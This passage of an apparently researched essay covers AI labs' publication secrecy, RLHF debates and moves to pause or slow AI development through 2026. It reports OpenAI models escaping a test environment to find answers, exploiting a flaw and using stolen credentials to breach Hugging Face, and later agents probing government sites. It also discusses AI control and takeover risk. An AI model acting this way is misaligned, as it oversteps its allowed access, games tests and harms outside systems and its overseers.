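The rule also assumes that outsiders read the work and use it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, once argued that they mostly don't, because hardly anyone cites the typical paper and engineers ignore theory until somebody shows them a striking demonstration. Steven Byrnes replied that the danger comes from a few pioneers who know what they are looking for. In his analogy, an engineer who wants to build the first rocket doesn't follow the news about faster trains, but she will read obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles. Wentworth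 said in the same discussion that this had persuaded him. Another researcher pointed out that obscurity is poor protection because alignment research can't do much good if nobody reads it.

Anthropic's study of "induction heads", small mechanisms inside language models that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, soon became an example of published research that could speed up AI. By 2023 two papers on improving AI had cited it as a main motivation, and their authors confirmed this. Both papers came from the same laboratory, and people who looked for other cases had trouble finding any.

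### OpenAI's turn from openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within days, Scott Alexander argued that publishing everything would help the least careful developers if takeoff were sudden and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, discussed this objection in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024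 in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

Bostrom (2017) argued publicly for distinguishing between kinds of openness. He thought it was probably good for developers to be open about their safety techniques and goals. He also expected the short-term effects of openness in general to be mostly good, but thought that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. The winner might then be a developer that had skipped every precaution that took time. A year later, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it still published most of its research but expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, while sharing more research on safety, policy and standards.

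OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. These fears had little to do with speeding up AI. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. It also got OpenAI used to deciding what to release model by model.

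OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. He said it made no sense to give AI away if it was going to be unbelievably powerful. He also said safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change.

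Sutskever's public remark overstates how much his own view changed. He had held the same view of powerful AI seven years earlier, and had seen openness as a way to recruit. The reversal was in OpenAI's public policy, and it came when OpenAI had much more to sell. An outsider who joined or trusted OpenAI in 2015 because of its promise to publish could not have known that its founders expected to drop that promise.

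He also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That has not happened, even at OpenAI. In January 2025 Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August it released the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2. By then Chinese companies were giving away strong models, and OpenAI was losing developers to them. Altman's later view that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced fits this return to releasing models, but OpenAI still does not explain how it builds its best ones.

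Secrecy delays the spread of ideas less than a company might hope, because researchers change jobs. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in Ngo's *What just happened?*, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them to take language models much more seriously. DeepMind began work on its own large model the next year.

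### MIRI's private research

MIRI's policy was stricter than OpenAI's, and MIRI had no product to protect. From November 2018, it kept its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to understand the foundations of intelligence, and thought this work might lead to more capable AI five or ten years later in ways nobody could foresee.

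MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped its researchers think. It said they had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, because they would first have to work out whether it was safe to have them in public. The researchers reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where they had promised to keep everything private. MIRI added that much early science came from people working alone, who did not have to keep translating half-formed ideas into other people's language. A reader who worked on biosecurity recognised the researchers' reluctance to explore dangerous ideas, since people in that field also avoid discussing some dangers for fear of giving someone ideas.

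MIRI's secrecy policy meant that outsiders could not find its mistakes or build on its successes. When its main project failed in 2020, no outsider could help work out why, and anyone else with the same idea might spend two years learning that it did not work. MIRI had judged that keeping any dangerous insights private would matter more than these losses. It may have been right, but it found little that it thought worth pursuing, so the policy caused these losses while protecting few secrets.

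### Arguments about ideas and measurements, 2023–2024

MIRI's caution spread to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, where alignment researchers had been publishing freely. Soares, who supported this research, warned in April 2023 that its success would probably also show people how to build more capable networks. He suggested that researchers share such findings only within a group of people who had promised not to use them for that purpose. That same month, alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed sorting the work by risk. They would circulate fundamental insights privately at first and publish routine findings, such as another example of a known mechanism.

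One reader objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a theory, when much of its value would come from tools. Software gets better because thousands of people use it, complain and make small repairs. He would rather have AI arrive six months sooner if every developer could then look inside a model with good, widely used tools. Six months is a lot of time to lose, and whether the tools would justify it depends on whether developers would use them to look for dangerous behaviour or only to make the model score higher.

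In May 2024 Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, went further and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI. She argued that many more people were trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe, so almost any insight would help the wrong side. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed, saying that AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test and don't know which ones work. Chan agreed with Gao and added that several of the most useful neural network tricks had worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave.

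Gao's reply suggests a more useful rule than Leake's. An untested idea from a stranger is unlikely to speed anything up, while a well-run experiment showing that a technique makes large models 20% cheaper to train might do so within weeks. Gao also thought that people afraid to discuss capabilities would become afraid to think about them. MIRI had noticed the same fear in 2018 and responded by keeping its research private, whereas Gao wanted people to be less afraid. MIRI's approach works only for researchers who have colleagues they can talk to in private.

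Christiano had meanwhile defended a different sort of openness, arguing in July 2023 that people should share what existing models can and cannot do, including as agents, even though investors would read the results too. He thought this would substantially reduce the danger, because governments and developers can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. His estimate that faster work on agents was roughly neutral, described in the previous section, was part of this argument. If speeding up agents does almost no harm, the benefit of better information outweighs it. People who think it does great harm see publishing a measurement of a new ability as a way of promoting that ability.

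### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest dispute of this kind concerns a method that alignment researchers developed, published and saw become part of nearly every chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a developer typically trains a language model like this:

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
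3. The first model practises on further requests, and the developer adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano began this work at OpenAI in 2017 for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plan for alignment was to have people judge an AI's actions and train it on their judgements. He expected the plan to fail eventually, because people cannot judge work they don't understand, and because an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to study remedies, such as giving the judges AI assistants or having two AIs debate in front of them. But most researchers he talked to thought even the basic version would need too much human labour, so he set out to show that it was practical.

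RLHF proved very practical. In 2022 OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way and which grew faster than any earlier consumer product.

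Christiano defended his work two months later. He argued that RLHF had had little commercial effect, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In return, he argued, alignment researchers had learned how to put their ideas into practice and could study how the basic method failed. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

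Habryka was astonished that anyone could say this just after ChatGPT came out. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of new investment in AI. Christiano instead attributed the success to OpenAI turning the model into a conversational assistant and making it easy to use, and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

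The two then worked through the numbers and found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and that Google and Microsoft had begun to race. Their estimates still differed by a large factor, around five, but they concerned the release of a product as much as the publication of a method, and Christiano had left OpenAI almost two years before the release.

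Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, but mistakes the larger model, which was ordinary GPT-3, for one that had already learned from people's written answers. The result therefore measures the benefit of imitation and RLHF together, and doesn't show that adding RLHF to imitation was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI also compared models trained by imitation alone with RLHF models of the same size. Raters still preferred the RLHF models, but by a smaller margin, so this comparison supports Ngo's conclusion much more weakly.

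Better evidence comes from a competitor, DeepMind, which used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who had doubted that RLHF would work, said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Habryka and Ngo also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened its users in February 2023, apparently because it had not had the same training, but that explanation began as an outsider's guess. Overall, the evidence suggests that Christiano underestimated RLHF's value to the companies.

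In *What just happened?*, Ngo mainly criticizes how alignment researchers justified work that sped up AI. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then added RLHF, and many excused this by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. But that other person was usually another alignment researcher with the same excuse. Each may have been right that stopping alone would change little, even though together they were doing much of the work. Ngo does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he argues that nobody, including the people involved, should trust estimates of such effects from people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended.

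Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do, answered that RLHF was the right place to start. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debate itself had helped or only the human judgements that came with it. He also thinks that current models could have been much more dangerous, and that alignment research deserves some of the credit.

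Christiano had justified RLHF as a step towards better methods. He admitted in 2023 that he had expected those methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need, and Ngo says that, to a first approximation, they never came. This weakens the defence, because companies have kept RLHF and sold it while the better methods are still missing years later.

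### What Anthropic withheld in 2026

The terms of METR's investigation at Anthropic allowed the company to redact anything not already public, so most of the best evidence is missing from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

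METR had encountered nothing like this a few months earlier, when it investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. No redaction affected the conclusions of the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), except where the report noted it. Companies seem readier to let outsiders publish evidence that their models could misbehave than evidence of how the companies make faster progress.

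Sam McCandlish gave a safety reason for the redactions, in addition to the commercial one. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

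The safety reason is serious. Mowshowitz notes with regret that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research down. A rival could use that analysis to decide where to spend its money. But it is also what outsiders, including the governments that have to decide how to respond, would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Other people could follow that criticism and disagree with it. If METR made a similar mistake in November, only METR and Anthropic could find it.

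Anthropic would remove some of this conflict by setting a date for publishing the evidence. Secrecy does less to slow rivals once they have discovered the same thing, which has recently taken months rather than years. If the company kept the evidence private long after that, fear of helping rivals would no longer be a good explanation.

AI that does alignment research will make it harder to decide what to publish. Marks describes the hope for such AI as a chain in which each generation must be safe enough not to seize power and useful enough to help people make the next generation safe. Ngo answers that a company gets no clear warning of how close its AI is to seizing power, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. He also expects an AI trained for alignment research to be about as good at capabilities research, and Gao wishes people would stop training models to do alignment research.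 A company that published its training method would help its rivals automate their research too. If it kept the method private, outsiders would have to take its word that the AI's alignment research was honest and correct.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI's original promise and its 2018 statement that it expected to publish less are both clear and dated, and it did publish less. By the time it acted on the argument for secrecy, that argument was already familiar. Alexander had made it in public within days of OpenAI's founding, and Sutskever had accepted much of it in private within a month. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. So the main change between the original promise and the secrecy of 2023 was that the models became more powerful and more valuable. Sutskever himself said competition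 was the stronger reason for the secrecy.

Safety and commercial interest usually both favour secrecy, so the cases where they conflict are more telling. Marks describes one in the discussion of *What just happened?*. He reasons that if he would be glad for every AI developer to have a piece of his research, he is probably not doing it to help Anthropic win. Yet he admits that he publishes less than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would improve competitors' products, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning. Safety is a reason to publish this last group of results, but commercial interest prevents it. Marks would like a rule requiring AI companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research they publish.

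Companies also control what their staff say for reasons unrelated to rivals. In the same discussion, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. DeepMind's safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal argument. Middle managers had resisted because they worried about bad publicity, and many of them did not know that AGI might be near.

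The clearest cases of people keeping quiet for the sake of safety involve researchers who had nothing to sell. Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus knew that language models reason better when they write out their steps more than a year before this became common knowledge, and did not spread it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague spent part of a retreat in early 2023 discussing how to turn language models into capable agents, then wrote none of it down and went back to theory. He says that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next two years, and that nobody gets credit for holding back. One reader suggested publishing ideas in encrypted form and revealing them once others had caught up, but another replied that proving an idea was good would take nearly as much work as using it.

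These people also cannot tell whether their silence helped. Gao and others pressed EleutherAI, which builds open language models, not to publicise the same reasoning trick. He now says it may have made no difference, and he is not sure he would do it again.

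## Slowing AI down: from dismissed idea to stated plan

People in AI safety had long thought it respectable for researchers to slow AI down a little by keeping good ideas to themselves. Until about 2023, few of them thought it worth trying to slow down anyone else. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported a slowdown. But Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause seven months earlier, and the governments whose help the companies wanted had not agreed to slow anyone down.

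### Four kinds of slowing down

"Pausing AI" can mean at least four things, which differ in who has to stop and on what terms.

| Proposal | Who slows down | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | One developer | When it chooses | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
| Conditional pause commitment | The developer that made the promise | If a model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards exist | Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 |
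| Coordinated slowdown | All the leading developers or countries | For a fixed time, or at a pace they agree on | The six-month pause proposed in 2023 |
| Ban | Everyone, by law or treaty | Until the technology is safe, or for good | MIRI's draft treaty |

An objection to one kind of slowdown may not apply to another. A careless rival can overtake a company that pauses alone, but not if the rival has to pause too. A coordinated slowdown needs some way to check that everyone complies, which a company pausing alone doesn't need. So Dario Amodei can reject a pause and still ask the industry to slow down without contradicting himself.

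### Why people dismissed the idea

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons she had heard for not trying. She noticed a double standard. People had spent a decade and a half on a plan to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When they gave up and somebody suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, they said coordinating so many people was unrealistic.

Yudkowsky had argued that a slowdown could buy only a little time, because GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be. Grace replied that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with no agreement between them have all avoided cloning people. Economic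 pressure to develop a technology can also be surprisingly weak, even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. None of her examples attracted nearly as much money as companies now invest in AI, so they are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely. She also thought a short delay well worth having, since one extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years to do something useful.

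Others worried about alienating the people who build AI. Steven Byrnes expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers thinking of alignment researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in her survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. She also objected to the word "we" in these discussions, because if campaigning would offend alignment researchers' friends, people without such friends could do it instead.

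The most serious worry was that slowing down would hand the lead to someone careless, such as a reckless company or a hostile government. Grace answered it with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. A player's average results are:

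| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Each side does better by matching its rival, whether the rival builds AI or refrains. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building regardless of what the other does. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, this game becomes an arms race too, and above 90% a sensible player refrains even if the rival builds.

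Grace says she made up the numbers, and the 5–10% risk from her survey falls well within the range where the game is an arms race. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, refraining is the better choice at any risk above about 8%, if the rival also refrains. The upper limit stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. Between those limits, whether to race depends on whether you can trust the other side to hold back. Grace had shown that mutual restraint could be stable, but not what a company should do if it expects its rivals to build. Anthropic later used the left-hand column to justify dropping its pledge.

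She guessed that trying to slow AI down was probably a good idea, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing it without thought.

### The letter of 2023

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the time for experiments, but a weaker one to people who wanted governments to use it to write rules, since governments could have started without a dangerous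 model to examine.

Polls showing that the public liked the idea of a pause encouraged Holly Elmore to start organising the campaign group PauseAI US. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her that a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They said that the public might agree with a pause but did not care much about it, and that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement or for politicians. Many of them also considered superintelligence inevitable, and some thought it wrong to regulate AI at all.

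Elmore is a campaigner writing from memory, but other sources support her. Grace met much the same resistance a year earlier, and the three-step plan of 2024 assumed that nobody could halt AI soon. Elmore's title refers to her theory that people forget holding an opinion that has since become unacceptable. If she is right, many of those who dismissed a pause in 2023 will remember having been open to it.

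Her evidence that opinion has moved is mixed. In 2026 Mitt Romney, the former presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians would find the subject too weird. She also counts the White House's use of export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable as a partial pause. But the controls stopped customers from using a finished model for several weeks, which is different from stopping companies from training new ones.

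### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, people who thought a halt impossible had an alternative, which was a commitment to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic made the best-known such commitment that September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stricter protection against misuse and theft, and if Anthropic could not provide this in time, it would pause. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next level of ability in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined.

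Anthropic (2026) lists the effects it had hoped for:

1. Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching a model, and so build them sooner.
2. Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might eventually become law.
3. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
4. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would have seen the danger and would help.

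Anthropic thinks the policy did motivate its staff. They built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and the company put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies.

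The thresholds did much less to persuade anyone, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Once its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety.

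On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons: the ambiguous thresholds made the public case weak, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it had recognised from the start that it would probably need help with the later requirements. It had counted on thresholds and governments to bring that help, but neither brought it.

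Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes goals for improving them, along with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It announced the change as a restructuring, without using the word "pause". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say plainly that Anthropic dropped the commitment.

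They also point out that the promise had been weaker than it sounded. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So well before 2026, the policy let Anthropic avoid pausing in the situation it later gave as its reason for abandoning the promise.

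Critics felt that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some now trust its other commitments less. According to Semafor, one of the company's board members defended the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison supports the critics, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would later want to get free. A promise to stop is useful only if it holds when the company has reason to break it, such as when competitors are "blazing ahead", as one executive put it.

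Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The prospect of a costly pause had already given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. But they think a pause would have been a more believable warning than a report admitting to unacceptable risk. They also think that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

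Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for AI that does AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could replace one of its entry-level researchers. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer promises to make the case, only to pursue its published goals. Eight months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR used a more recent baseline, so its estimate doesn't show that a model has crossed the new threshold. But the acceleration that the old requirement was meant for came soon after Anthropic dropped that requirement.

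### Why the plan of 2024 failed

The three-step plan of 2024 relied on such promises to buy time. The second part of *Have we already lost?*, written in early 2026 by someone who had helped to draft the original proposal for these policies, concedes that they seem unlikely to work as intended. Under that proposal, companies would "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities". Most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were much looser, and many do not mention withdrawing a model. According to the essay, xAI had plausibly already broken its policy.

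The essay gives other reasons for pessimism. AI was improving so fast that programming might be fully automated by 2028, and the plan needed more time than that. The more ambitious attempts to understand neural networks had not produced major results. Most of the skilled people in AI safety now worked for Anthropic, so the field would share the company's mistakes, though several readers disputed that the field had lost its independence. The American government that took office in 2025 openly opposed "AI safety", and on election night in November 2024 the essay's author had already concluded that AI governance was now "on hard mode". Anthropic's promise to pause remained in place for another fifteen months.

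The essay's answer to the question in its title is still no, partly because makeshift alignment techniques were working better than its author had expected. Within months, people at the AI companies started asking for ways to slow down, and the plan's assumption that a halt was politically impossible began to look less certain.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a coordinated slowdown came from Kokotajlo and his colleagues in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains it, the plan works like this:

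1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor. The authors estimate that this would cover 98.5% of the chips.
3. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together until AI is about as able as the best human experts in the mid-2030s.
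4. They stop there and put many copies of these AIs to work on alignment, in data centres that the AIs could not escape from even if they wanted to. They build superintelligence only when they are confident that it will be safe.

The plan calls for going reasonably fast because the agreement might collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. It also assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can by hiding the remaining 1.5% of its chips. By its calculations, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

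That calculation depends heavily on slowing research on algorithms as well. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then within about two and a half years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them can do today. Plan A does try to slow this research, but one reader on LessWrong thought the plan should go much further and make spreading new discoveries a crime. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge whether AI was safe. Other readers preferred the authors' stricter alternative, Plan S, which would delay superintelligence for decades. Kokotajlo said it might even be better than Plan A.

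The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, so it cannot show that an American government would choose to slow down. It does give China, which is behind, a reason to agree. It also answers the complaint that nobody could say what a slowdown would involve or how it would end.

### The companies ask for help

Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 within a day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI down, such as ways to verify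 that everyone is complying, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

A security breach had frightened them. Two OpenAI models, looking for the answers to a test they were taking, had broken out of the test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter.

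Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing, whatever the others do. If so, a company would break any agreement it could break secretly. If the companies are instead playing Grace's game, each would hold back once it was sure the others would too. The signers' request makes sense either way, because reliable inspection would catch cheats in the first case and show honest companies that the others were holding back in the second.

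In September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, so a more capable group with the same faults might do catastrophic damage. He also thought the old objection to a pause no longer applied, because the latest models were an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research and an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

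He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a slowdown but would help anyone trying to arrange one.

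Some outside experts were not convinced either. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that AI may soon automate its own research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They recommend preparing for a slowdown, for example by developing ways to verify agreements, though they are not certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm.

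### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI, meanwhile, paused some of its training in August, although many people had said no company could. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on models it was preparing to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Altman cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. He presented the decision as fulfilling a commitment to step in when abilities outran safety. So a conditional commitment seems to have influenced OpenAI six months after Anthropic gave up its own, although an embarrassing break-in probably did too.

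On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* indicates that the company's agents had again been behaving unexpectedly.

Neither pause obviously harmed OpenAI. It released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the first pause. But two weeks is short compared with the few months that usually separate the leading companies, so we can learn little from these pauses about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

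Anthropic followed in November, when Amodei (2026) announced voluntary steps and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. Neither wait would limit how much each generation improved on the last.

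In February, Anthropic had argued that holding back alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. It did so anyway in November, although *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google had released four new models since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic evidently decided that it could accept a short delay it had not promised, which suggests that it could also have promised one.

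### Regulatory capture, or too little too late

Amodei's November proposals annoyed people who wanted less regulation and people who wanted more. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the same complaint, arguing that rules for the most advanced developers suit companies with large legal teams. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

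Some of Amodei's proposals do not fit the charge. He opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new rules. A waiting period would most disadvantage the companies whose models contribute most to research, including Anthropic. But slowing all frontier development would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a price that depended on its staying ahead. Le Pogam's point about officials is more serious than his point about lawyers, because a regulator with the power to block a model could use that power for political reasons.

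Other critics thought Anthropic was doing far too little. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. More than a thousand people signed within a week. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

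Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would develop it first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound every relevant country. His answer would show whether he disagrees with the campaigners mainly about what is possible, or would oppose a pause even if inspection were perfect.

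### Which objections survived

The old reasons for dismissing a slowdown have fared very differently.

| Reason not to try | What happened | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
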